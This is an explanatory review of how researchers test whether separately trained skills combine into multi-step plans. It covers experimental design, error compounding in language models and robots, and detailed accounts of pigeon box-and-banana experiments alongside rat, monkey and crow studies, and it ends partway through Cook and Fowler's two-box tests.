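# Composing separately trained skills into multi-step plans: what experiments on animals, learned policies and language models show

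## How to test whether separately trained skills combine

A robot has learned to open a drawer and, in separate lessons without a drawer, to pick up a key. Someone now shuts the key in the drawer and asks the robot to fetch it. The robot has done each step many times but has never done them in sequence. It might open the drawer and take out the key on the first attempt, poke at the closed front, or open the drawer and stop there.

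Researchers have set problems of this form to pigeons, crows, simulated animals, game-playing programs, robots and language models. Psychologists wanted to know whether an animal can work out a solution or only stumble on one. Engineers want machines to combine skills because nobody can train every sequence a machine will need. Ten skills make a thousand possible sequences of three, allowing repeats. In *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, a survey of machine-learning methods, Mendez and Eaton (2022) write that a service robot that can fetch objects and find its way around a university building should quickly learn to deliver a stapler to someone's office.

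### Terms

A *skill* is a learned behaviour or operation that can be trained and tested on its own, such as opening a drawer or reversing a string of letters. Papers on animals often use the word "repertoire" for this, and papers on machines use "atomic task" or "primitive". A *chained task* (also "compound" or "composite" task) needs several skills in order, each starting from the result of the one before. Mendez and Eaton distinguish this from another kind of composition, in which all the parts work at once. A robot arm putting a can on a shelf involves both kinds. It grasps, lifts and places the can in turn, which is a chain, and at every moment it also uses separate components to find a grip, plan a path and drive the motors.

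A *held-out combination* is a sequence of trained skills that never occurred as a sequence in training. How new it is depends on whether the learner has practised no sequences at all or many sequences but not this one. The experiments in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fall between the two. A language model learns five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing and rotating. For each operation, one training set includes it only as a single step and builds all longer sequences from the other four. The model is then tested on sequences that include the held-out operation.

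A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent picks its next action from its current situation. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by rewarding outcomes. For example, a robot tries movements and earns a point whenever the drawer ends up open. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the trainer supplies worked examples for the policy to copy. Either way, the policy is most reliable in situations like those it was trained in, and the middle of a chained task may be different. A robot may have practised with keys lying on a table, but a key in a drawer is in the dark, and the drawer's sides block the robot's wrist. *Coverage* is how well the training situations include those met in the middle of a chained task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows with a formal bound that when coverage is poor, even perfect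 accuracy on single skills does not guarantee success on the chain.

In *chaining*, each action creates the situation that triggers the next, so the sequence can be produced without representing the goal. For example, a robot that opens any drawer it sees and picks up any key it sees will fetch a key from a drawer, but it would also open the drawer if the key were on the floor behind the robot. *Planning* is choosing an action now by representing later steps and the goal they lead to. A planning robot opens the drawer because the key is inside.

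*Conditioned reinforcement* can explain how the first step of a chain is learned even when its result, such as an open drawer, is not the goal: a situation that has come before reward gains value and can itself reward the action leading to it. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, describes a rabbit that has often heard a click just before food. The click becomes rewarding, and the rabbit will learn new behaviours that produce only a click. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes how value can travel back through a long sequence. The last situation before the reward gains value first, then the one before it gains value by leading there, and with enough repetitions value reaches the first step.

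This matters for testing because an animal in the robot's place that has been rewarded for picking up keys already finds the sight of a key valuable. Any movement that brings a key into view is immediately rewarding, even before anyone has rewarded the whole job, so the animal can do some trial-and-error learning within a single attempt.

### Training apart, testing together

The standard design trains skills A and B separately, then tests the learner on a task that requires A followed by B. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) used it in *'Insight' in the pigeon* with pigeons that had learned to push a box and, separately, to climb on one. Each part of the design rules out an uninteresting explanation for success.

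Training skills separately rules out the least interesting explanation for a multi-step plan, which is that the agent learned the whole sequence earlier and is repeating it. That explanation is always possible with wild animals. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) retells a 1909 report by Charles Henry Turner of a snake that chased a lizard up a tree, then climbed a neighbouring tree and knocked the lizard to the ground from above. Turner acknowledged that nobody knew what the snake had done on earlier hunts, so what looks like a plan could have been a learned sequence. In a laboratory, the trainer controls the agent's history and has to keep the skills strictly separate. If one skill is opening a drawer and another is using a key, no key can appear in the drawer lessons, even by accident.

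Researchers must also test a combination before reward can teach it. A *first-trial test* therefore counts only the first attempt at each held-out combination. Rodrigues and colleagues gave food whenever a pigeon finished a puzzle, so they treated the first trial of each puzzle as the cleanest measure. Researchers can instead withhold reward throughout the test, but this causes *extinction*, the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. First trials yield little data for the training they require. Eight pigeons began the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, and the three that reached the final test, after about 92 sessions each, produced fifteen first trials across five puzzles.

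Machines are easier to test than animals because a frozen policy learns nothing lasting from one attempt to the next. Researchers can therefore run hundreds of attempts, each from a fresh start, and count every one as a first trial. A language model's training text may already contain the sequence being tested, but researchers can reduce that risk by using invented operations on meaningless symbols.

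Each control group lacks one skill. Some robots learn only about keys, others only about drawers, and all of them face the same closed drawer. If the robots without drawer training also get the key, that training was unnecessary, perhaps because the drawer opens when bumped. If they fail where the fully trained robots succeed, the missing skill was probably necessary. Control robots have also had less training overall, but teaching them an irrelevant skill for the same number of hours corrects for this. These control groups cannot show *how* the trained skills came together in the robots that succeeded.

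Failures also need checking, because an agent may fail a combined task only because it never properly learned one of the skills. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of language models that have to link several facts, uses an "atomic gate", which counts a wrong answer as a failure of composition only if the model reliably knows every fact involved. Some base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) had such low stability on the single facts, below 15 percent, that fewer than five cases at any chain length passed the gate. Without it, their many wrong answers would have looked like an inability to combine facts.

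### What a success shows

Researchers disagreed about what a success shows before this design existed. Edward Thorndike shut cats in a wooden cage whose door opened when they pulled a string. A cat bit and clawed at the bars until it happened to catch the loop, and it escaped faster over repeated trials. Thorndike took this as learning by trial and error. Wolfgang Köhler, who worked with seven chimpanzees on Tenerife, reported in 1917 that one of them jumped in vain for a hanging banana, paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a crate towards the spot and jumped from it to reach the fruit. Köhler called this insight, and objected that Thorndike's cats could not easily see how the string was connected to the door.

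The animals in these experiments could not report how they solved the problem, and their success alone does not show how they did it. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021), in *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, write that there are no insight problems, only insight solutions, because any problem one solver solves by insight, another can solve by working through it. So it helps to split the claim that "the skills combined" into separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

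The weakest claim is that the skills ran in order, and chaining is enough to make it true. The design above nearly establishes this claim, but it also needs an estimate of how often an agent would succeed by chance, since one that knows two skills and tries them at random will start with the right one half the time. Rodrigues and colleagues had pigeons steer a figure around a screen by pecking, and compared the birds' routes with those of a program that moved the figure at random until it reached the goal.

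Showing that the agent chose the right skills for a problem requires a further test, in which one of the trained skills does not help. An agent that uses every trained skill whenever its cues appear will pass any test in which all of those skills are useful. For example, an experimenter can put the key on the table, next to the closed drawer, and see whether the robot opens the drawer anyway. Rodrigues and colleagues included a puzzle of this kind, in which a trained shortcut carried the figure farther from its goal.

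The unhelpful option must also be attractive, or avoiding it proves little. Lind makes this criticism of experiments in which apes and ravens picked a useful tool over useless objects. Only the useful tool had led to food before, so conditioned reinforcement alone could explain the choice. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, addressed this problem by making a stick the right object to fetch in one condition and the distractor in the other. They did the same with a stone, so a fixed preference for sticks would fail half the time.

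The strongest claim, that the agent represented the goal and worked out the steps, needs extra tests that remove what chaining relies on. One way is to hide the stages from each other, as Gruber and colleagues did, so that the agent cannot see a cue for the next step while choosing the current one. They also included a shortcut condition, in which the crow already held the tool that would release the food and only had to ignore the intermediate stage. A bird following a practised order would still go for the intermediate stage.

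Another way is to change how much the animal wants the goal. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. The experimenters then let them fill up on that flavour or a different one for 45 minutes, and counted lever presses with no food on offer. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever had delivered than after filling up on the other. Habitual pressing would have been the same in both cases, so their pressing depended on the food they expected to get.

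That test concerns a single action, but it would probably be informative for a sequence too. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. When the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. By analogy, an animal that merely chains its actions might keep opening the drawer after it has lost interest in keys, while one that plans should leave the drawer shut. Passing the test would show that the first step depends on the goal, but not whether the animal worked out the steps in between. I would not expect any single test to establish the strongest claim.

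### How often a long chain should fail anyway

Long chains fail more often than short ones even when the agent combines its skills perfectly. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, then it completes *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 95 percent per step, ten steps succeed about 60 percent of the time and twenty about 36 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for the length at which success falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), rounded up. The last column below shows this length when *s* is one half.

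| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

The right yardstick for a chained task is therefore the product of the success rates on the separate skills, and only a shortfall below that product suggests trouble with combining. Measures in actual use do not always respect this. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ATOM-Bench*, a set of robot tasks built on the train-apart, test-together design, compute a Compositional Failure Share. They take the average score on the needed skills alone (AS) and the average share of the chained task completed (PSR), and divide the gap by everything the robot missed:

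CFS = max(0, AS − PSR) / (1 − PSR)

If a robot succeeds 80 percent of the time on the separate skills and 30 percent on the chained task, the formula attributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 71 percent, of the failure to composition. This helps distinguish robots that perform the individual skills poorly from robots that cannot combine them. But if a robot has an 80 percent success rate on each of two skills and can attempt the second only after completing the first, it completes the first step 80 percent of the time and the second 64 percent, an average of 72 percent. The formula then attributes 29 percent of the failure to composition, even though it results entirely from ordinary compounding of errors.

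Multiplying the success rates of individual steps assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and real agents do both better and worse than this predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Each turn told the models what to look up, so they didn't need to plan. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen that far until turn 69. Part of the cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

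In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent errors are a useful null model but not a confirmed law. The failures they review tend to cluster. For example, language models running a simulated vending-machine business made money in most runs, but in a few they began behaving erratically and rarely recovered.

In the other direction, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a model computing MD5, a standard function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 95 percent reliability per step, the whole computation would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, and an even chance of success requires about 99.65 percent. The researchers got reliable arithmetic by having the model do each small calculation several times and compare the answers. Multiplying the per-step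 success rates assumes that the first error is fatal, so the formula doesn't apply to an agent that can check and repair a step. A robot that notices the drawer has stuck and pulls again will succeed more often than the product of its per-step success rates.

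## Pigeons trained to push a box and to climb on it

Köhler knew little about what his chimpanzees had done with boxes before he hung up the banana, so he could not say how much of their success came from earlier practice. In 1978 Robert Epstein and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, at Harvard, began a series of pigeon experiments to challenge colleagues who attributed apes' feats to higher mental processes. In *On the orderliness of behavioral variability*, Epstein (2014) recalls that they wanted to show that pigeons could be trained with rewards to do whatever the chimpanzees were doing. If a known history of training accounted for a performance, there was no need to speculate about the thinking behind it.

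The box-and-banana problem was an obvious choice for this project, and pigeons were convenient subjects because they don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on one thing to reach another. A pigeon that did both had almost certainly learned to do so in the laboratory, where the trainers controlled what it learned.

### The 1984 experiment

Epstein and colleagues worked with eleven adult male pigeons, kept hungry enough that grain would serve as a reward. Most had been in other experiments, but none on problem solving. The experiments used a cardboard box 8 centimetres high and a toy banana 7 centimetres long, and usually took place in a round wire-mesh chamber less than a metre across. Four birds received the complete training, which had three parts.

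One part of the training taught the pigeons to push the box towards a target. The trainers first rewarded any push, then rewarded pecks at a green spot low on the chamber wall. Next they mounted the box on a thin wire, so that it could slide only in a straight line, and rewarded the bird for looking at the spot and pushing the box towards it. Once the bird did this reliably, they removed the wire and moved the spot farther away. The spot appeared at random places around the wall, so the bird had to look for it each time. The trainers gave no food for pushing when the spot was absent, and continued this until the birds stopped doing it. The banana was never in the chamber during these lessons.

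Over the same weeks the birds learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana hanging above it. During this training, the trainers fixed the box to the floor so that the birds could not push it, and never rewarded pecks at the box. They also occasionally left each bird alone with the banana out of reach, until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it.

For the test, the trainers hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor near the edge of the chamber, put the box somewhere else and left out the green spot. No bird had ever earned food by pushing the box while the banana was present, and they had deliberately extinguished such pushing.

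Three of the four birds behaved almost identically. Each stretched and turned beneath the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, the bird began pushing the box towards the banana, looking up as it went and correcting the box's path. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (Epstein, 1985) gives their solution times as 49, 67 and 101 seconds. The fourth bird did nothing useful for 20 minutes under 1,000 watts of extra lighting the experimenters had added for filming. When they turned the lights down, it solved the problem in just under four minutes.

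The other seven birds each lacked part of the training.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot; climbing and pecking; jumping extinguished | 4 | Three solved it in under two minutes, the fourth after 24 minutes, once the lights were dimmed |
| The same, but jumping not extinguished | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
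| Climbing and pecking; pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Pushed the box over much of the floor; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking; no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking the banana only | 2 | Stretched towards the banana and gave up |

The two birds that could only peck faced an easier version of the problem, with the box already under the banana. One stumbled onto the box and fell off. Neither reached the banana in 10 minutes, so the birds probably had to be taught to climb.

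The birds that pushed the box without aiming it are the most informative comparison, because they had every other component of the solution. They rarely looked up while they pushed. One of them happened to stop with the box in a suitable place, and it then climbed and pecked like the birds that did aim. A suitably placed box could therefore be enough to prompt climbing and pecking, however it got there.

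### Epstein's explanation, and the step it left open

Epstein and colleagues explained the successful performances as a series of effects of training. The bird has learned to attend to the banana when it hangs over the box, and to push the box when the green spot is present. At the start, the test scene resembles both training scenes, so both behaviours are likely and they compete, which makes the bird seem puzzled to an onlooker.

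The competition ends because one of the behaviours weakens. Stretching towards the banana brings no food, and the bird has already learned that jumping at an unreachable banana brings none either, so it turns to the box. When it faces the box head-on, the situation is nearly the same as when pushing brought food, except that the spot is missing, and the bird starts to push. The bird that still jumped fits this explanation, since it kept trying to reach the banana directly for several minutes before it touched the box.

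Pushing the box also leads to climbing and pecking, because each push towards the banana brings the scene closer to the bird's cue for those actions, the familiar sight of the box beneath the banana. Epstein calls this *automatic chaining*. Two of the three quick birds climbed and stretched towards the banana before the box had reached it, as one would expect if climbing became more likely as the scene grew more familiar.

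The middle step, pushing the box towards the banana, remains to be explained. The bird had learned to push the box towards a green spot, but the test had no green spot. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the reason the birds pushed towards the banana was "unclear and still under investigation". This step matters most for the question of planning, since a bird that understood what the box was for would also push it towards the banana.

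Their preferred answer was *functional generalization*. Animals often respond to a new object as they would to a familiar one that looks like it. In functional generalization, the objects need not look alike, and the animal responds to one as it does to the other because both have been linked to reward. A small pilot test supported this. Two birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot, but had never been rewarded for pecking the banana, did not push the box towards the banana. After the experimenters rewarded them for pecking the banana, each bird looked at it and pushed the box to it. The banana looked the same in both tests, so its appearance cannot explain the change.

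The other answer, suggested to them by the psychologist Neal Miller, was that two tendencies blend. The bird is inclined to peck towards the banana and to push the box, and together these make it push the box towards the banana. By 2014 Epstein considered this blend the main explanation and added that functional generalization might also contribute. The 1984 results fit the blend explanation poorly, however. The two birds trained to push without a target had also learned to peck the banana, so the two tendencies should have combined, yet these birds pushed the box all over the floor. Birds seem to need training in pushing towards some target.

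Epstein later turned the verbal explanation into a set of equations, which he called generativity theory. Each behaviour has a probability, and a computer updates all the probabilities together in small steps. One constant sets how fast a behaviour declines when it goes unrewarded, another sets how fast reward strengthens it, and others set how much each behaviour raises the chance of another. The output is a set of overlapping curves showing which behaviour is most likely at each moment. Epstein's 2014 examples are of a group of people trying to tie together two hanging strings and one person moving a spot across a touch screen. The curves match the order of their actions well. However, the parameters have to suit each problem, and Epstein writes that to his knowledge nobody else has used the equations.

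### Three skills, then four

In the 1984 training, the birds often climbed onto the box and pecked the banana, so they had already practised the last two steps of the test in sequence. Epstein's 1985 experiment trained these steps separately. One pigeon learned to push the box towards the spot, to peck a banana hanging within reach of the floor, and to climb onto a box with nothing above it. The training took 39 sessions and 28 hours over 11 weeks. This bird had never seen a box under a banana, so it had not learned to treat that sight as a cue to stop pushing and climb, as the earlier birds had.

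The bird still solved the problem in about a minute, but clumsily. It seldom looked at the banana while pushing. It got the box near the banana after 34 seconds, then nudged it back and forth for another 18 before climbing. Once on the box, it faced the wrong way, made a preening movement, stumbled, flapped its wings, then turned round and pecked the banana nearly ten seconds after starting to climb. Epstein judged the performance not especially insightful, because Köhler had required an insightful solution to run smoothly from start to finish.

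Epstein explained the untidy ending by *resurgence*, the tendency of older behaviours that were once rewarded to return when a more recent one is no longer rewarded. The banana had taken over the role of the spot, so whenever the bird pushed the box past the banana it pushed it back again. Because pushing was not rewarded, it died out with the box still nearby, and climbing returned. The bird then happened to turn its head, saw a banana within reach and pecked it, although in Epstein's view it had not climbed in order to do so.

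This behaviour is harder to explain as planning than that of the 1984 birds. A bird that had worked out the solution should have climbed as soon as the box was in place, then looked for the banana once it was on top. But the explanation came after the fact. Epstein says that the principles used in 1984 predicted the confusion and the pushing towards the banana, but that the earlier account failed at the point where the bird had to stop.

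Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, trained another pigeon to peck open a clear plastic door, as well as to push the box towards the spot, to climb, and to peck the banana. In the test, the box stood behind the closed door and the banana hung on the other side of the chamber.

The bird stretched towards the banana, approached the door after about ten seconds, pecked it open and kept pecking at it. For nearly a minute it alternated between door and banana, and at 107 seconds it began to push the box out. Halfway across the chamber it stopped, climbed onto the box and stretched towards the banana, which was still out of reach. It got down, pecked weakly at the door, climbed and stretched again, then resumed pushing. It repeatedly overshot the banana and pushed the box back, by a smaller distance each time. After 237 seconds it climbed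 onto the box and pecked the banana.

The bird used every trained skill, but some at the wrong time. It pecked the door after it was open and climbed the box while the box was still too far away. Chaining produces such errors when the cues for several skills are in view at once. Opening the door is also weaker evidence of foresight than it might seem, because doing so had earned food in training and stretching no longer did. The bird therefore had reason to peck the door whether or not it wanted the box. Epstein acknowledged that the attempt could easily have failed. For example, the box might have become stuck behind the open door, or a skill that appeared too early might have died out before it was needed.

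### Luciano's pigeons and the banana they pushed away from

M. Carmen Luciano repeated the three-skill experiment at Boston University and then analyzed its components. Luciano (1991), in *Problem Solving Behavior*, first trained a single pigeon with no laboratory history and did not extinguish jumping and flying. On the first trial, the bird stretched towards the banana, pushed the box to it, stopped, climbed and pecked. Neither this bird nor the four others in the study jumped or flew at the banana in the main tests, so extinguishing those attempts is not always necessary. Luciano gave no food for the solution, and the sequence broke down on two further trials. On one of them, the bird pushed the box under the banana and stood on it but could not see the banana.

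Her second experiment addressed the step that Epstein and colleagues could not explain. If the banana takes over the role of the green spot, a bird trained to push the box away from the spot should also push it away from the banana. Luciano trained two pigeons to push towards the spot and two to push away from it, and rewarded all four for pecking the banana. She then tested them before teaching any of them to climb.

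Both birds trained to push towards the spot pushed the box towards the banana, though one also pushed it in other directions. One of the two birds trained to push away from the spot pushed the box away from the banana, five times on one trial and twice on another. The other moved the box weakly, in no consistent direction.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, say only that the two push-away birds failed the test, which omits the result that made the test worth running. One bird pushed the box away from the banana, exactly as it had been trained to push it away from the spot. This is hard to reconcile with the blend explanation, since an inclination to peck towards the banana should have moved the box nearer to it.

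The birds that pushed the box to the banana had not yet been trained to climb. One of them did climb onto the box during the test, but it had often done so while learning to push, and Luciano treats this climbing as accidental. Pushing the box to the banana, the part of the 1984 performance that most resembles foresight, therefore occurs even in birds that have not been trained to reach a banana from a box.

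The evidence for transfer still comes from only four birds, and one of them showed none. Luciano looked for a reason in the training records. Some birds had mostly pecked the spot when they pushed the box, and others had mostly just turned their heads towards it. The bird that showed no transfer had pecked the spot in only 28 percent of its rewarded pushes, against 48 to 83 percent in the other birds. Luciano hypothesizes that, because the birds also had to peck the banana, the shared action helped the banana take over from the spot.

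After Luciano taught climbing to the two birds that pushed towards the spot, neither solved the whole problem. Both had all the skills by then, but some skills were stronger than others. One bird had been rewarded for 2,183 directed pushes and 374 climbs, and she thinks this kind of imbalance affected the order in which the skills appeared. The earlier unrewarded tests may also have done some harm, because by the last test the birds had encountered the banana and box together several times without reward.

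Ellen and Pate had already challenged Epstein's explanation in a 1986 reply, *Is Insight Merely Response Chaining?*, on empirical and conceptual grounds. They concluded that the two sides differed in attitude and that no experiment would settle the matter. That looks too pessimistic, because the two views make different predictions about whether a bird will push the box away from the banana, and about whether it will choose a box that can be stood on over one that cannot. Cook and Fowler later gave their pigeons this choice.

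### Repeating the experiment with other pigeons

Before that choice test, Cook and Fowler repeated the single-box experiment with two new pigeons, using a wooden box and a black dot that could appear anywhere on the floor. One bird solved the problem on the first test in 166 seconds. The other pushed the box around the arena for the full 20 minutes, often passing near the banana, and never climbed. The experimenters reread the 1984 paper and saw that they had skipped the step of extinguishing pushing when the dot was absent. They had also rewarded the bird the moment the box touched the dot. The bird may therefore have learned to push until food arrived. They added periods without the dot and a two-second delay before each reward. After six more sessions the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push moved the box closer to the banana.

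The bird that failed had both skills by any ordinary description. But it had not learned in training when to stop pushing, so it never moved on to climbing.

In *Treino desigual dos comportamentos pré-requisito prejudica a interconexão de comportamentos em pombos*, Neves Filho, Knaus and Garcia-Mijares (2025) deliberately trained the skills unequally. They gave two pigeons twice as many sessions of pushing as of climbing and pecking, and two others the reverse. The skill with less training also had a lower passing standard, 50 percent correct in one session instead of 90 percent in two consecutive sessions. None of the four pigeons solved the problem on the first test, and only one had solved it by the third.

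They also describe an experiment their group published in 2021, in which pigeons earned food for pushing and water for climbing and pecking. None of the four birds combined the two skills. After retraining with food for both, two of the four did. Two comparison birds, trained with food throughout, solved the problem on their first test.

### Rats, monkeys and crows

The same research group has adapted the design to other species. In *Insight in the white rat* (Neves Filho, Stella and colleagues, 2015), rats learned to dig through wood shavings and, separately, to climb stairs. In the test, shavings covered a tunnel that led to stairs with food at the top. Two rats that had learned both skills solved it in under three minutes. Four that had learned only one skill failed, and only one of them succeeded after the experimenters taught them the missing skill and tested them again. The order of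 training and testing seems to matter, although either the earlier failure or the brief, late training could explain this result. In a follow-up by Neves Filho, Dicezare and colleagues, all the rats solved the task, and those that had learned the two skills over the same period were fastest.

*New Caledonian Crows Can Interconnect Behaviors Learned in Different Contexts* (Neves Filho, Knaus and Taylor, 2019) summarises research in which capuchin monkeys learned separately to join two pieces into a longer tool and to rake in food with a tool. The monkeys failed to combine the skills when they had learned to join the pieces in a test chamber and to rake in their living quarters, but succeeded when they had learned both in their living quarters. The place of training may have become part of the cue for each skill.

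Training the skills unequally has had inconsistent effects. Pigeons trained this way failed, and in a later study so did rats given twice as much practice at digging as at climbing. Capuchins trained unequally solved the problem more suddenly than those trained equally.

The 2019 crow experiment used a longer chain. Six wild-caught New Caledonian crows had learned skills for other studies, some of them months earlier. They could drop a stone into a tube to release food, pull a ring to open a cloth door, and choose the baited box from two clear ones. Four had also learned that opening a cloth door could let them into another cage. In the test, the food device stood in the crow's own cage and the stones lay in a clear box in the next one. The bird had to open the door, fly through, open the box, take a stone, carry it back and drop it in the tube. Nobody had trained the crows to open the door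 between those two cages and cross, or to carry a stone from one cage to another.

One crow managed this on its first test, in 5 minutes 27 seconds, after returning without a stone and inspecting the device. The other three with the full set of skills opened the door and crossed but did not bring a stone back. The experimenters gave them one session of finding stones scattered about a room and taking them to the device. One then solved the problem at once, and the other two did on their second attempt. The two crows that had never opened a door to reach another cage received the same session and never solved the problem.

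Neves Filho and colleagues argue that this was more than chaining, because three of the four successful crows also solved two new versions in which the stones and the device had changed places. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a bird that responds to cues will also change the order of its actions when the cues change places. On their first solutions, all the crows also opened the empty box, although they could see through its clear walls that it was empty. Two of the three ignored the empty box on the new versions, but by then they had already opened it and got nothing. Other experiments with this species test the point more directly by hiding one stage of the task from the next.

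### What so few animals can establish

Much of the argument in this literature rests on very few animals: two rats with both skills, one crow on a first test, one pigeon combining three skills and one combining four. In *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving*, a letter defending the first experiment, Epstein (1984) wrote that all three birds with the relevant training had solved the problem the first time they met it. His count omits the fourth fully trained bird, which needed 24 minutes.

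An untrained pigeon does not push a box across a room, climb it and peck a toy banana, so the chance of success by luck is close to zero and even one bird's clear success on a first trial is informative. Epstein similarly thought the success of the four-skill bird, his first and only attempt, was significant even if other pigeons were to fail. A few successes are enough to show that separately trained skills *can* combine without rehearsal, but they give little evidence of how often this happens or which parts of the training are needed.

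The evidence on which parts of the training are needed comes from comparing pairs of birds. Nine of the 1984 pigeons could climb, and six of those solved the problem, including all five that had learned to push towards a target. If the six successes had been distributed at random among the nine birds, the chance that they included all five would be 1 in 21. This is fairly good evidence that learning to push towards a target matters. The evidence is weaker for finer distinctions, such as whether birds need to have jumping extinguished. On that question, the 1984 comparison relies on one bird, and Luciano's result points the other way.

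The pigeon studies together give a rough success rate of eleven in fourteen on the first full test. This counts only birds that had all the needed skills, trained with a single kind of reward and without deliberate imbalance, and leaves out those that Cook and Fowler first tested with two boxes. All seven of Epstein's birds succeeded, compared with four of the seven trained by others. Luciano complained that Epstein's papers did not state how well a bird had to perform each skill before the test. If Epstein tested birds only when they seemed ready, that might account for some of the difference.

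None of the eight birds trained with uneven practice or with two kinds of reward solved the problem on the first test. A weak skill may partly explain the failures of the four with uneven practice. A bird that performs one skill correctly 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent should complete both about 45 percent of the time, and four such birds would all fail about one time in eleven. But each of the four real birds had up to 20 minutes to keep trying, so a weak skill alone probably does not account for all four failures.

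## Pigeons offered tools that do not help

Epstein's pigeons had only one box, and pushing it to the banana was the right thing to do. A bird that knew it could stand on the box would have pushed it there, but so would a bird that had simply earned food for pushing boxes towards targets. To tell these birds apart, an experimenter has to add a tool that training has made just as attractive but that does not help.

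Psychologists call the ability in question *means–end reasoning*. In *The irreconcilability of insight*, Shupe (2024) requires that the animal find and carry out intermediate steps toward a goal, and that it understand that those steps are the right ones because they help to achieve the goal. Chaining can produce the right steps without this understanding.

### A red box

Cook and Fowler needed pigeons that could solve the box problem before they could ask what the birds understood about it. Both birds in their single-box experiment solved it, 1A on its first test and 2B on its second. The experimenters tracked the box on video in these successful tests. It started about 30 centimetres from the banana. 2B moved it 27 centimetres in all, close to the shortest possible route, and on the way climbed up three times and looked at the banana. 1A moved the box 136 centimetres, and 86 percent of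 its pushes brought the box nearer the banana.

About ten days later, both birds were tested with a red box of the same size and weight. In three training sessions they had stood on this box and pecked the banana for food, but the trainers had fixed the box to the floor, so the birds had never pushed it. In the test, the box stood away from the banana. Both birds solved the problem, but 1A took 470 seconds and 2B took 586. 1A waited 130 seconds before touching the box, and 2B waited 185. Both then pushed it, although only standing on it had ever earned them food.

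Cook and Fowler offer two explanations for that first push. The birds may have had something like a concept of a box and its uses, or they may have transferred the habit of pushing from the wooden box, which had the same shape. The result fits both explanations, and the long delay does not decide between them, because the red box had never moved before and even a bird with a good plan would have had reason to doubt that it could be moved.

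### One box to stand on and one with spikes

For the main experiment, Cook and Fowler built two blue boxes of equal size. One had a flat top. The other had an upturned funnel instead of a top, which rose four centimetres above the edge and had blunt metal spikes along its sides, like the devices that keep pigeons off buildings. The experimenters saw a pigeon perch on the spiked box only once during training and testing, briefly and in an awkward posture.

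Bird 1A took part again, along with 3L, a pigeon with no experimental experience. Each learned to push both the flat and the spiked blue box to the dot, one at a time, for the same reward. Just before the first test, 1A took about 31 seconds on average with either box. 3L averaged 33 seconds with the flat box and 46 with the spiked one, a difference well within the spread of its times. The trainers used only other boxes to teach standing, so neither bird had ever earned food by standing on a blue box. The two blue boxes therefore had the same history of reward and differed only in whether a pigeon could use them.

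In the test, the two blue boxes stood at equal distances from the banana, which was out of reach, and the experimenters gave no food. A bird that wanted a box to stand on should have pushed only the flat one, while a bird that pushed in response to seeing a familiar box should have pushed both. The percentages in the table are the share of a box's movements that brought it nearer the banana.

| Bird and test | First touch: flat / spiked | Flat box moved | Spiked box moved | Reached the banana |
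|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, first | 14 s / 23 s | 108 cm (53%) | 138 cm (73%) | No |
| 1A, second | 46 s / 29 s | 335 cm (48%) | 237 cm (69%) | No |
| 3L, first | 32 s / 53 s | 597 cm (53%) | Pushed to the edge of the arena | 214 s |
| 3L, second | 73 s / 20 s | 183 cm (75%) | 302 cm (55%) | 262 s |
| 3L, flat box alone | n/a | 45 cm (92%) | n/a | 24 s |
| 3L, third | 3.4 s / 5.4 s | 103 cm (55%) | 64 cm (69%) | 57 s |

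The birds showed no consistent preference between the flat box and the spiked box. They touched the flat box first in three of the five tests with two boxes. In the four of those tests where distance was measured for both boxes, the flat box moved 729 centimetres in total and the spiked box 741. In three of these four, a larger share of the spiked box's movements than of the flat box's brought it nearer the banana. Bird 1A went back and forth between the boxes for about two minutes, then pushed less and less. It did not reach the banana in either test.

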